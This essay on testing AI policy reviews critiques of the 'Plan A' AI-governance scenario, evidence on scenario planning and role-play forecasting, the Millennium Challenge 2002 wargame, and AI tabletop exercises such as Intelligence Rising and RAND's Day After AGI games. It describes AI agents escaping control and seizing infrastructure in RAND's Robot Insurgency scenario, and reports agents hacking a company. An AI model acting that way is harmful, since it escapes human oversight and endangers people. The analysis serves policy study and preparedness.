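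In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. AI is the main issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the next president makes a deal with China. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and put nearly all of them in data centres that both sides can audit. All AI research happens in public, while customers' conversations with AI stay private. The governments let AI improve gradually until the mid-2030s, when they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment before allowing superintelligence in 2040.

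The scenario estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to build the most dangerous AI it can, and calculates that this AI would take more than a decade to become decisive. According to Alexander, this is one reason the plan can't simply pause for fifty years. How many chips can be hidden affects how long the deal can safely last, but a summary of the plan would probably treat the two separately.

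The deal also has a fail-safe. If the deal collapses, a new race would be much faster than the one it stopped, because computing power will have grown enormously in the meantime. Each side therefore builds its new data centres where the other can destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and has kill switches for the other's chips. The paper's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

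### The dry tinder objection

The most detailed criticism is about this fail-safe. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with flammable buildings. He had raised the problem when he read a draft of the plan.

Davidson uses the plan's figures, in which computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and about 100-fold again by 2040. He reports the authors' estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo instead guessed about three times faster. The table shows how long an explosion would take under each estimate, assuming it would have taken a year in 2030.

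| When the deal fails | Computing power compared with 2030 | Five times faster per tenfold increase | Three times faster per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About two weeks | About six weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours | Four to five days |

Governments would have little time to react under either estimate. But if inspectors need three days to confirm that someone is cheating, they would be too late in 2040 under the first estimate and might just be in time under the second.

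Davidson doubts that the two countries could detect cheating and destroy the data centres fast enough, but he is most worried that they would choose not to destroy them. Plan A needs China to destroy American data centres if America cheats, even though America would then destroy China's. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops America from attacking Russia, and it would stop China from attacking the data centres in the same way.

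China would also lose more from doing so. In the plan, it has a little over half as much computing power as America by 2040. If both sides destroyed everything except the chips they keep in storage, it would have a tenth as much. They would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could rebuild the data centres, and by then those factories and robots make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American export controls on its chips, and that the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

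Davidson suggests starting the other way round, by freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could add more chips later, whereas nobody would want to destroy chips already built. The drawback is that progress through software may depend on reasoning that people can't read, while larger models can reason in readable text. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and he supports the basic logic of Plan A.

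Defenders of scenario scrutiny hope for this kind of result. Nobody could have made these calculations about a proposal to "negotiate a slowdown with China". The disagreement is now about questions that people can investigate, such as how much faster research goes with more chips.

### Objections that didn't need the detail

Most of the other criticism was less precise. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, sorted it into ten common objections, including that America would never carry out the plan, that China would never do so, and that the plan is too fast or too slow. People could have raised most of these objections after reading a one-sentence summary, and he expected most people to do so.

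The detail did help some critics. Kyle Corbitt couldn't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if the reason was that Canada is an easy target for America. Ramez Naam listed the plan's restrictions and argued that they violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and privacy. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the government never takes over the AI companies, which would be simpler and probably popular. This looks like a real gap, because a government that believed superintelligence was coming would have strong reasons to seize it. The story may therefore fail its own test of incentives.

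But the deepest disagreement is about the premise. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, observed that the plan is based on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive by 2040 unless people make a huge effort to stop it, while many of its critics implicitly assume that AI will remain an ordinary technology. Critics who assume this have no reason to care where the data centres go. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the whole scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to start.

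### Assuming that America chooses well

The scenario doesn't apply the test of incentives to America. Alexander explains that America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart it when that serves its interests. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the government does what his team recommends. An Astral Codex Ten reader replied that this assumption is so far-fetched that the plan's smaller problems don't matter.

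That goes too far. Any recommendation describes what would happen if somebody followed it, and it's worth knowing whether the plan would fail even if they did. Davidson's criticism applies no matter how wise the president is in 2029.

However, the assumption covers much more than one decision. America has to keep choosing well until 2040, through the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, while companies lobby for exemptions and people gradually forget what frightened them. Alexander says the authors' explanation is that trustworthy AI forecasters will help voters and politicians see which policies work. They may, but the plan then relies on AI for the political wisdom needed to manage AI.

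The assumption also hides a problem in the bargain itself. *AI 2040* explains in detail why China would agree, partly by arguing that China is losing and would therefore benefit from an enforced tie. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the access to algorithms and the time to catch up that would attract China are what Washington is most likely to refuse, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Following America's incentives as strictly as China's would have exposed this problem before the scenario reached the signing of the deal.

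In August, Kokotajlo put the chance that governments adopt the plan at 18%, up from 15% before OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing another interview with him, report that he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan goes ahead. Together these figures give about a 15% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe (0.18 × 0.85 ≈ 0.15). Most of the doubt is about adoption, which the scenario assumes.

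People are also poor judges of what is politically possible. One commenter, dave kasten, compared reactions to Plan A with guessing in January 2020 whether Trump would pay extra unemployment benefits during a pandemic. A realistic scenario written that month would probably have left those benefits out.

In the scenario, almost nothing important happens until the deal with China. Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first, because this may be easier and would make a deal more likely. He said this was the main piece of feedback that had persuaded him. It's the same kind of mistake as the missing verification technology, but the authors spent most of a year on the scenario without correcting this one.

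### The costs that defenders concede

The AI Futures Project had listed four drawbacks of the method in advance. One is that readers get stuck on specifics, because a scenario doesn't show which parts its writers are confident about or which ones matter to the argument. This happened with Plan A. Richard Ngo, who had helped critique it during drafting, complained that readers couldn't tell which parts were goals and which were included for realism. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, pointed to a supplement that separates the two, but readers have to find it themselves.

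Scenarios also take a long time to read, so busy officials need a short list of ideas as well. A writer who has filled in many details may feel surer of the plan while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. The group thinks outside reviewers can help with this false confidence.

The paper suggests that perhaps the biggest drawback of scenario scrutiny is becoming too attached to one scenario. It cites the simulation heuristic, people's tendency to think an event is more likely when they can easily imagine it. To counter this, it recommends choosing policies that would also work in many other plausible futures and writing more scenarios with different starting points. This makes the method similar to scenario planning, but the group distinguishes the two because scenario scrutiny tests and strengthens a single plan.

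### Testing a plan against several futures

A scenario planner would begin by asking whether superintelligence will arrive around 2030 or AI will remain a normal technology. Buterin, unlike both camps, doesn't know which to expect. He finds Plan A naive but better than the alternatives in the first case, and would oppose it in the second. Thezvi, who takes the plan seriously, agrees that it would be a very large mistake if superintelligence weren't coming before 2050. Buterin prefers to start with measures that are useful either way, such as more secure hardware and better defences against pandemics, though he accepts that they don't settle whether to slow AI down. A scenario in which superintelligence arrives around 2030 can't show what harm Plan A would do if AI remained a normal technology.

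The best-known case of scenario planning comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Pierre Wack, who led the work, described it in two 1985 articles for the *Harvard Business Review*. In the early 1970s, most of the industry expected oil to stay cheap and plentiful. Wack's team looked at each exporting country's reserves and at how much income it could usefully spend. The countries with the most oil had the least need for more money, so they had good reason to leave some of it in the ground. The team also worked out what would have to happen for business as usual to continue, and concluded that it would take three miracles at once. This is very close to scenario scrutiny, applied to the company's existing plan.

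The price of oil rose about fourfold after the war of October 1973. Wack believed the scenarios had helped Shell's managers understand the change and respond sooner than their competitors, and people retelling the story have since credited the scenarios with much of the company's later success. The analysis seems to have been good, but the evidence for its effects is much weaker, because it comes from one company, described years afterwards by the man who ran the exercise. Shell differed from its rivals in other ways, and a company that listens to its planners may be better managed in general. Companies whose scenarios missed the shock also had less reason to write articles about them.

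Experiments can separate the effects of scenario planning from those of the company that uses it. *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are presented as gains or as losses. It also improved the quality of decisions on the study's measure. But experiments like this test how people decide, not whether they turn out to be right, because it could take ten years to see whose strategy succeeds.

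Phadnis, Caplice, Sheffi and colleagues (2015) studied experts' judgments of long-range investments. The experts became more favourable to an investment after considering a scenario in which it was useful, and less favourable after one in which it wasn't. Using several scenarios moved them towards more flexible options but didn't reliably make them less confident, although advocates of the method often claim it will. If the same is true of AI policy, people who read only Plan A will tend to favour it, and people who also read a scenario in which AI progress stalls will look for a version of the plan they can reverse.

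Reviews of the wider literature don't provide much firmer evidence. Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette (2023) reviewed earlier reviews and found that researchers still disagree about how to classify types of scenario planning, which makes it hard to say which types work.

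## What wargames add when other people choose the moves

When the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, one small team decided what America would do, how China would respond and whether the response would work. In a wargame, different people make these decisions. *Defense Analysis* (2023), a US Government Accountability Office review of American military wargaming, defines wargames as representations of conflict in which players make decisions and respond to the consequences.

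A game can produce a new idea, a forecast of what real opponents would do, or a change in how the players think. The case for games is strongest when the goal is new ideas, because a single game can reveal a move that the designers missed. Acting out a conflict has also predicted real decisions surprisingly well, but only in fairly ordinary disputes where somebody had already listed the possible outcomes. There is very little evidence that games improve players' judgment.

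### How a game works

In a typical game, the designers describe a starting situation and divide the players into teams, usually Blue for their own side and Red for the opponent. Each team gets a private briefing on its aims and resources. The teams meet separately, choose their moves and send them to a control team of umpires. The umpires work out what happens, using a computer model, a set of rules or their own judgment, and tell each team only what it could plausibly find out. The outcome becomes the situation for the next move. At the end, everyone meets to compare what they were trying to do with what was actually happening.

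Players can even keep secrets from their own side. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded Red's forces in a large American exercise in 2002, hid his plans from the diplomat playing his head of state. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), he recalls suspecting that the diplomat was doing the same and confirming it only afterwards, when he read the man's notes. Software also removed Blue's true positions from Van Riper's screens. A lone author would have known everyone's plans and had to pretend that the characters didn't.

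Reviewers can correct some of a lone author's mistakes, but when they find a step implausible, they usually let the author choose the replacement. In a wargame, an opponent chooses the move and has a reason to look for the most damaging one.

### Things that would never occur to the author

The best-known argument for having other people choose the moves in a wargame comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that no amount of rigour or imagination lets a person "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him". Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020) traces the argument to "The Role of War Games and Exercises", his chapter in the 1987 book *Managing Nuclear Operations*.

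This is true almost by definition, and it applies to someone writing about AI as much as to the students who didn't notice the missing branches of the fault tree. A game won't necessarily supply what is missing, because ten players with the same training may all overlook the same thing. Games help most when the players know different things or want different things. Putting players on opposing sides ensures that they want different things, but they may still have the same knowledge.

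A veteran of early Cold War crisis games told the broadcaster WGBH that he had expected it to be easy to invent situations that would escalate to the brink of nuclear war. The designers of his first game wanted to study the headquarters of America's nuclear bombers, because they assumed that the war would quickly turn nuclear and the important decisions would be made there. Over many games, hardly anything happened there. If he had written these crises as stories, he would probably have written the escalation, because his characters could not have refused to escalate.

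The players' restraint is weak evidence about real leaders, who face different pressures. But he learned from it that his expectation needed a better argument.

### Role-play as a forecasting method

Schelling also claimed in 1961 that no straightforward analysis would predict the outcome of such a conflict or map all the routes to it, but that a game could generate this complexity. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tested whether acting out a conflict predicts what the real parties decide.

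Kesten Green, a New Zealand forecasting researcher, used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognize. They included a nurses' strike, a dispute between American football players and team owners, and a steel company's argument over whether to buy new plants. The role-players were mostly university students. Each read a description of one role, adopted it and then read about the conflict. They formed groups with one person in each role and acted out the dispute, typically for up to an hour, until they reached a decision or ran out of time. They then picked the closest match from a list of possible decisions.

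Other participants, mostly students, read about the same conflicts and used their unaided judgment to pick the most likely decision. Green also emailed 558 game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, and 21 sent forecasts. Averaged across the six conflicts, the role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the participants using unaided judgment 28%. Picking at random would have scored 27%.

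The game theorists did better than the role-players in one case, about a drug company's board deciding what to do with a harmful product. The consumers the product might hurt had no representative in the role-play, so the board members could argue only with each other. Green dropped this case because it didn't involve interaction between opposing parties. This was reasonable, but he did it after seeing the results, and it reduced the game theorists' average to 28%.

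In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) added three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to predict: an employee's grievance about her pay grade, a telecoms takeover and a 1975 dispute in which Iraq threatened to bomb a Syrian dam on the Euphrates. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for the eight remaining conflicts.

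| Conflict | Picking at random | Unaided novices | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
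| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

This was not what people expected. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and his collaborator J. Scott Armstrong asked 77 people how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for student role-players.

Each role-play forecast came from several people, but that is probably not the only reason the role-players did better. In Green's figures for combined forecasts, the role-players' most common answer was correct in seven of the eight conflicts and the game theorists' in only three, so asking more game theorists would probably not have closed the gap.

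### Thinking about the roles

A scenario writer tries to see a dispute as each side would, without a group to act it out. Green and Armstrong tested a short version of this in *Role Thinking* (2011). They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 undergraduates to think about how the parties in nine conflicts would see their situation, and then to forecast what those parties would do. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%. Random guessing would have scored 28%, and groups who acted out the same conflicts scored 60%.

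This result is discouraging for anyone writing both America's moves and China's. However, it doesn't directly test scenario writing, because the participants didn't spend months revising their answers as the *AI 2027* team did. Nobody has compared scenarios revised at that length with role-play on conflicts whose outcomes are known. Knowing more about conflict may not help much either, since Green and Armstrong found in *Value of Expertise For Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* that experts relying on their own judgment were only slightly more accurate than novices.

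An older experiment that Green describes suggests why role-playing might work better than thinking. Linda Babcock and her colleagues told half their participants they would represent the complainant in a legal dispute, and the other half they would represent the defendant. Both groups then read identical documents, but each group's estimate of a fair judgment favoured its own side. Someone imagining both sides at once may be too reasonable on behalf of each, while role-players take on the biases of the people they are playing.

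### How far to trust the result

Green and Armstrong did almost all of this work. Armstrong supplied much of the data for the early conflicts, and in 2005 Green could find no comparable tests by anyone else. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) argued that the design had favoured game theory, so role-play's true advantage was probably larger. He may be right, but he was judging research he had helped produce.

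The game theorists were also unpaid, so they had less incentive than a consultant would. They spent about 40 minutes on each conflict in the first study and don't seem to have built formal models. The studies therefore compare role-play with quick answers from game theorists, and a serious attempt at modelling might do better.

The correct answer was sometimes debatable. Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, and in three of the eight conflicts most of them thought no option fully matched what had happened. This doesn't seem to explain the role-players' advantage, because their forecasts also scored higher for usefulness, at 6.6 out of 10, compared with 4.3 for the game theorists' forecasts and 4.1 for options chosen at random.

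### Why AI conflicts may be different

In six of the eight conflicts, the list of possible decisions was written after the dispute had ended. Someone who knows how a dispute ended can make sure the list includes the real outcome. Nobody can do this for a struggle over superhuman AI, and Schelling argued that whoever writes the list may never think of the entry that matters most. Green therefore tested whether role-players can choose the right outcome from a short list, which is much easier than discovering an outcome nobody has considered.

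The roles are also harder to play. A student playing a nurse or a manager with a budget in a pay dispute has some idea what that person wants. But a student playing an AI system with goals its makers didn't intend has no real example to imitate, and will probably fall back on films or on whatever theory of AI they already believed.

Umpires also matter more in an AI wargame than in the nurses' dispute, where the outcome was whatever the players agreed. The outcome of an AI race depends on how quickly the systems improve and whether inspectors can find hidden chips, which the players can't settle by negotiating. The umpires have to supply the answers, so part of the result is their own forecast.

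In *Role Playing: A Method to Forecast Decisions* (2001), Armstrong concluded that role-play predicts best when two parties in conflict respond to a large change. This is a reason for optimism, because America and China would fit that description fairly well after a sudden advance in AI. Green's closest case is the conflict between Iraq and Syria, two military governments massing troops on their border. Nine of the ten role-play groups correctly predicted that Syria would release more water. But six of the eight game theorists did too, so role-play added less here than in any other conflict.

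A role-play might therefore forecast how officials would respond to a particular treaty offer, if everyone accepts the umpire's account of what AI can do. It's much less likely to forecast what the AI will do.

### What happened in Millennium Challenge 2002

Van Riper's exercise, Millennium Challenge 2002, shows how the organizers of a game can discard its most informative result. It cost $250 million and combined computer simulations with live manoeuvres. The scenario was set in 2007 and had Blue, the American force, test a new concept called "rapid decisive operations" against Red, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf.

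Blue sent Red a list of demands that expired on 27 July. Early that morning, Van Riper saw a second group of American amphibious ships enter the Gulf. He had already tried twice to open talks, and America had publicly adopted a policy of striking first. He concluded that Blue was going to attack, so he attacked first, using aircraft, ships and missiles at once. According to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024), Red defeated the simulated American battle group in ten minutes, launching some of its attacks from commercial ships.

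Van Riper had also planned around Blue's ability to intercept his communications. He used couriers for his most sensitive messages, and his control towers signalled aircraft with flashing lights instead of radio. He relied on commanders who knew each other well enough to act without detailed orders.

The attack was foreseeable. One of Blue's intelligence summaries had described Red aircraft flying over water in ways that suggested practice for a coordinated strike on a valuable ship. On paper, this was one warning among many, but the game showed how badly things could go if Blue didn't act on it.

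### How the controllers took over

The controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired naval officer who assessed the hits had judged the losses much heavier. Van Riper wrote that the controllers had worked backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue. The original result was also flawed, because the simulation prevented Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. But when the naval officer removed every hit by those missiles, his count of lost ships fell by only one.

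From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent instructions to Red's forces through another officer. Real troops had to land on fixed dates, and the simulated defences were in their way. The controllers had Red's air defences switch on their radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and planned to turn off any that survived. They also refused to let Van Riper use chemical weapons. When Blue couldn't gather enough forces to take four islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. Blue couldn't find Van Riper's character, so the controllers gave Blue his location every day until his scheduled death on 9 August.

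Van Riper publicly called the exercise "rigged". In his report, he wrote that it was hard to see how anyone could use a scripted event to assess the new concept. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the restart. He asked whether it was better to leave a force that died on the first day idle for the next 13, or to revive it and get 13 more days of experiment. Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, later acknowledged in its report that scripting had ensured Blue's victory.

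Pace's defence of the restart is reasonable. The troops still needed practice, and organizers can replay a game as often as they like if they keep a record of the first result. The mistake was to treat the scripted part as a test. According to the exercise directive, the purpose was to "demonstrate and assess" the concept, but a demonstration has to reach its planned ending, so it can't also assess whether the plan might fail.

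The opening days of the exercise produced a useful warning, but we can learn almost nothing from the rest about how a real war would go. Even the opening was a weak forecast, because it was one attack by one unusually inventive commander. Nate Jones, who obtained the report, argues that the exercise foreshadowed the challenges America faced in Iraq from 2003. He is right about low-tech warfare in general, but no Iraqi force destroyed an American fleet.

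The umpires' assumptions could have distorted even an honest game. They believed that once Blue had destroyed Red's other communications, Red would switch to phones, which Blue could intercept. Red had to brief them at length on how Van Riper actually ran his forces. An umpire in an AI game could make a similar mistake by ruling that a strange but workable move fails, and the players might never find out.

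### What a few games can show

More than twenty years later, the Pentagon still had trouble learning from its games. GAO found that the Pentagon stored information about its games in systems that don't share data, and that none of the five military services had set standard education or qualifications for wargamers. The Pentagon also hadn't assessed the risks of relying on outside organizations to run its games. GAO made ten recommendations, which the Pentagon accepted, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*. Sharing data matters because a surprising result means more if it happens again with different players, and analysts can't check that if they don't know about the other games.

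Some wargamers are harsher. *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center*, a 2022 commentary from the Center for a New American Security, says that many games lead to reports based on bad data and shaped by personal and institutional bias. The Pentagon's leaders began a campaign to revive wargaming in 2015. About five years later, *When the World's at Stake*, published by War on the Rocks, concluded that nobody yet knew whether the department's games were working.

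A few games are a poor basis for a forecast even if the players behave exactly like the real decision-makers. Suppose real leaders would make a certain move one time in five. There is then about a 51% chance (0.8³) that the move never appears in three games.

Running more games would fix that problem, but it wouldn't fix a bias in who plays. Designers tend to invite people they know, and those who accept are interested enough in the subject to give up a day or two. If they are all more worried about AI than the average minister, or more willing to take risks, then thirty games will repeat the same error and make it look like a reliable finding.

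A wargame can produce a useful new idea even if its players aren't a representative sample. If one odd player finds a way round a treaty, the treaty's drafters can investigate that loophole whether or not anyone else would have found it. They need engineers or lawyers to check it. More generally, Becca Wasser, who runs the gaming lab at the Center for a New American Security, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that people should always pair the results of games with additional research.

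Wasser also warned that two participants can draw different lessons from the same game, which makes it hard to know whether playing improves anyone's judgment. Players can draw the wrong lesson. In a review midway through Millennium Challenge, Blue's commander cited a planned special-forces raid as a sign that a new planning database was working. Van Riper reports that the controllers had given Blue the information for the raid directly, and that the organizers later made it look as if it had come from the database.

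Players can also ignore a correct lesson. Before a change to New Zealand's electricity market, the power company Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of competing generators. The executives' behavior in these roles differed so much from what they expected of real competitors that the company disregarded the exercise. A manager later told Green that the exercise had predicted the future, "as we were to find out to our cost".

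## What tabletop exercises on AI have found

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion or role-play in which participants respond to an unfolding scenario. Researchers have run hundreds of them on AI since 2020, with players ranging from students to former deputy secretaries of US government departments.

Reports on these exercises often describe what usually happens in a game. To learn anything from this, a reader needs to know whether the players chose it or the designers built it into the game. For example, frequent hacking is partly a result of the design if the rules give every team a way to hack its rivals. But if facilitators keep offering teams the chance to delay a dangerous AI system and the teams keep refusing, that is mainly the players' choice.

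Tabletop exercises on AI have produced good lists of what governments would lack in an AI crisis and revealed a few patterns in how people behave in a race. They provide almost no evidence about how fast AI will advance or what it will do, because the designers and facilitators largely decide both in the exercise.

### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) looks back on 43 games that three of the co-authors ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total.

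A typical game has 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team can take any two actions, such as proposing a treaty or blockading Taiwan, and decides which AI research to pursue. It can keep its actions or its research secret. All the teams commit to their choices before they know what the others are doing, and then the facilitator works out what happens.

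In the exercise, AI progress follows a technology tree, a diagram with two lines of research. One is on language and modelling the world, and the other is on systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Teams advance through four levels, and the products they develop along the way can cause problems that somebody has to deal with. At the fourth level, a team can build "radically transformative AI", which the designers expect to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Even after careful safety work, whether this AI is safe usually depends partly on a dice roll.

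The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, because they wanted players to consider that possibility. They say that real progress up to 2024 was closer to the game's pace than they had anticipated. This may reflect well on the game's technology tree, but it isn't something the players discovered. Players could speed up research by putting more resources into it, but only along the path the designers had drawn.

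### What kept happening, and why

In nearly every game where research was public, the companies raced each other. Often, more than one team reached the final level on the last turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind launched an attack to stop the leader from finishing. Players agreed to slow down or develop the final system jointly in only a few games, and somebody usually broke the agreement.

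Sudden crises also changed the course of many games. Facilitators caused some by introducing new start-ups, but many came from other players. Teams often discovered near the end that a rival had stolen their research. In around a third of the most recent games, competition over computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the rules relevant to most of their recurring themes, which makes it easier to separate the designers' contribution from the players'.

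| Theme | What the designers or facilitators provided | What the players did |
|---|---|---|
| Governments fall behind companies | New AI products keep creating problems unless governments act early | Government teams mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared |
| Theft of AI research | Teams have "cyber power" and can act in secret | They used it widely, and many victims hadn't secured their work |
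| Broken agreements | The facilitator may ask each party privately whether it will comply or cheat | Usually at least one party cheated |
| China nationalizes companies more easily | American attempts may have to pass extra checks representing Congress or the courts | The Chinese government and company teams worked together without being told to |
| Elections disrupt American policy | An election takes place every two turns, and dice help decide the winner | Players often abandoned the previous president's strategy |

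The first theme, companies racing ahead, is the one most obviously built into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they report that this happened in most games. The result is only partly circular, because the government teams could have acted early and usually didn't. But each government had only two actions per turn to cover everything, including elections and Taiwan. If the rules had allowed five, there might have been more regulation.

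The theme of broken agreements is also hard to interpret. A facilitator who privately asks a team whether it wants to cheat reminds the team that it can. Real governments don't need reminding, so the question may be realistic, but how often teams cheat still depends on how the facilitator asks and how easily the rules let cheating go undetected.

### The offer nobody accepted

The most striking result is that no team in the 43 games delayed releasing radically transformative AI because of safety concerns. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered that option to a team that was about to release. Many of the players already knew about AI risk, and the company teams had often spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was.

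Part of the explanation may be that players knew when the game would end. Teams often reached the final level on the last turn, when they could no longer benefit from waiting, and the rules included conditions for winning. Real companies also feel pressure to release their products, but they have no fixed last turn. A version in which nobody knew which turn was the last would be a better test.

Some teams paused development before the final level, which often led to better endings, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that this is less realistic. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. The researchers note that this could reflect the player's own views or a cynical attempt to gain "soft power", one of the game's resources.

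The games are much weaker evidence about China. The facilitators found that players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. But most players came from Europe and North America, so their portrayal is evidence of what educated Westerners think China would do. The facilitators also doubt that players who role-play confidently do so accurately. Over the years, the facilitators became more willing to accept China winning the race. Some of their reasoning doesn't depend on the games, since they would rather lose a race and keep Western independence than face a global catastrophe.

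### How the facilitators recorded the games

Facilitators were supposed to complete a form after each game, describing the main events and rating how strongly 11 themes had featured, but they did so for 17 of the 43 games. For the paper, each of the three facilitators wrote their own answers to three broad questions, using their old forms as a reminder. They then grouped the answers in a session led by a fourth author, who hadn't run any of the games.

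Much of the record therefore consists of what three people remembered, sometimes years later. The paper gives few exact counts, and phrases such as "quite a few games" could mean anything from five to twenty. The three facilitators had also designed the game and regularly swapped lessons while running it, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They acknowledge all of this, and also that the game didn't reflect the importance of small AI start-ups.

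Their players were also unusual. All five conference games took place at effective altruism meetings, where concern about AI risk is common. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI or AI governance, or were training to. This probably made the moves better informed, but most players had heard the same arguments about AI races as the designers.

### RAND's simulated crisis meetings

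The American research institute RAND runs shorter exercises for people closer to government. In its Day After AGI series, 10 to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a security crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Players hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and discuss what the president should do. Then they learn how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and discuss it again.

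In RAND's "Day After" games, nobody plays China, the AI or the public. Their actions are scripted, and RAND writes the second turn in advance, which makes the exercise easy to repeat. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 sessions using nine scenarios in about a year. They took more than 1,400 player hours, with 13 to 14 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds. Girven says the games are meant to improve preparedness, not to predict events.

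The reports share the title *Infinite Potential*, the name of RAND's platform for the exercises. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) cover four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. It begins with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and systems that control water and power. In Los Angeles, 26 people die, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attack came from AI agents outside anyone's control, which are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

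Of the 50 players in the four sessions, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In one session, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The results therefore combine the views of officials, some of whom have advised presidents, with those of analysts, and shouldn't count as a survey of policymakers.

### What the players found they lacked

The players' most urgent need was to know who had launched the attack, which was predictable because the scenario hid the culprit and then asked them how to respond. The more useful finding was that the right response depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they wanted to respond forcefully to discourage it from moving against Taiwan, but if the AI was acting alone, they needed China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. They couldn't do both, so a wrong guess in the first few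 days could make the right response impossible.

They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind the attack, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised and protecting military communications. The case for these steps doesn't depend on an AI takeover being likely, because they would also help against an ordinary cyberattack.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines. They then realized that they didn't know which machines were most at risk, how to shut down only those, or whether the government could organize it. They would also need cooperation from the foreign companies that had made many of the robots.

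In every session, players recommended working with companies and foreign governments once they learned that the AI was out of control. Players pointed out in only one session that an AI spread across the world's networks had probably compromised the ordinary communications they would need to do this. If RAND had stopped after one session, it would have had a three-in-four chance of missing this problem.

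The method's weakness is that it almost always produces a list of gaps. RAND's analysts read the notes from each session to find capabilities that players wanted and "playbooks" (prepared plans) that someone should write. Players can ask for secure communications, backup power systems and a private channel to Beijing without deciding which to fund first. The lists are a good source of questions for engineers and budget officials, but they don't show which gap is the most dangerous.

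### How the scenario shapes the answers

Some of RAND's other results follow closely from the crisis it chose. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten sessions with 119 participants on the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. In the scenario, the virus causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. They may be right, but almost anyone would want early warning after being told that a pandemic had started. If investigators in the scenario had caught the makers before the virus escaped, the players might have ranked intelligence work first.

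Other results can't come from the players. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare" describes seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and then escalates to attacks on AI infrastructure. According to the report, players found that hostile messages succeeded because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. But no members of the public took part. The campaign's success was written into the scenario, and the players gave their opinion of why it succeeded.

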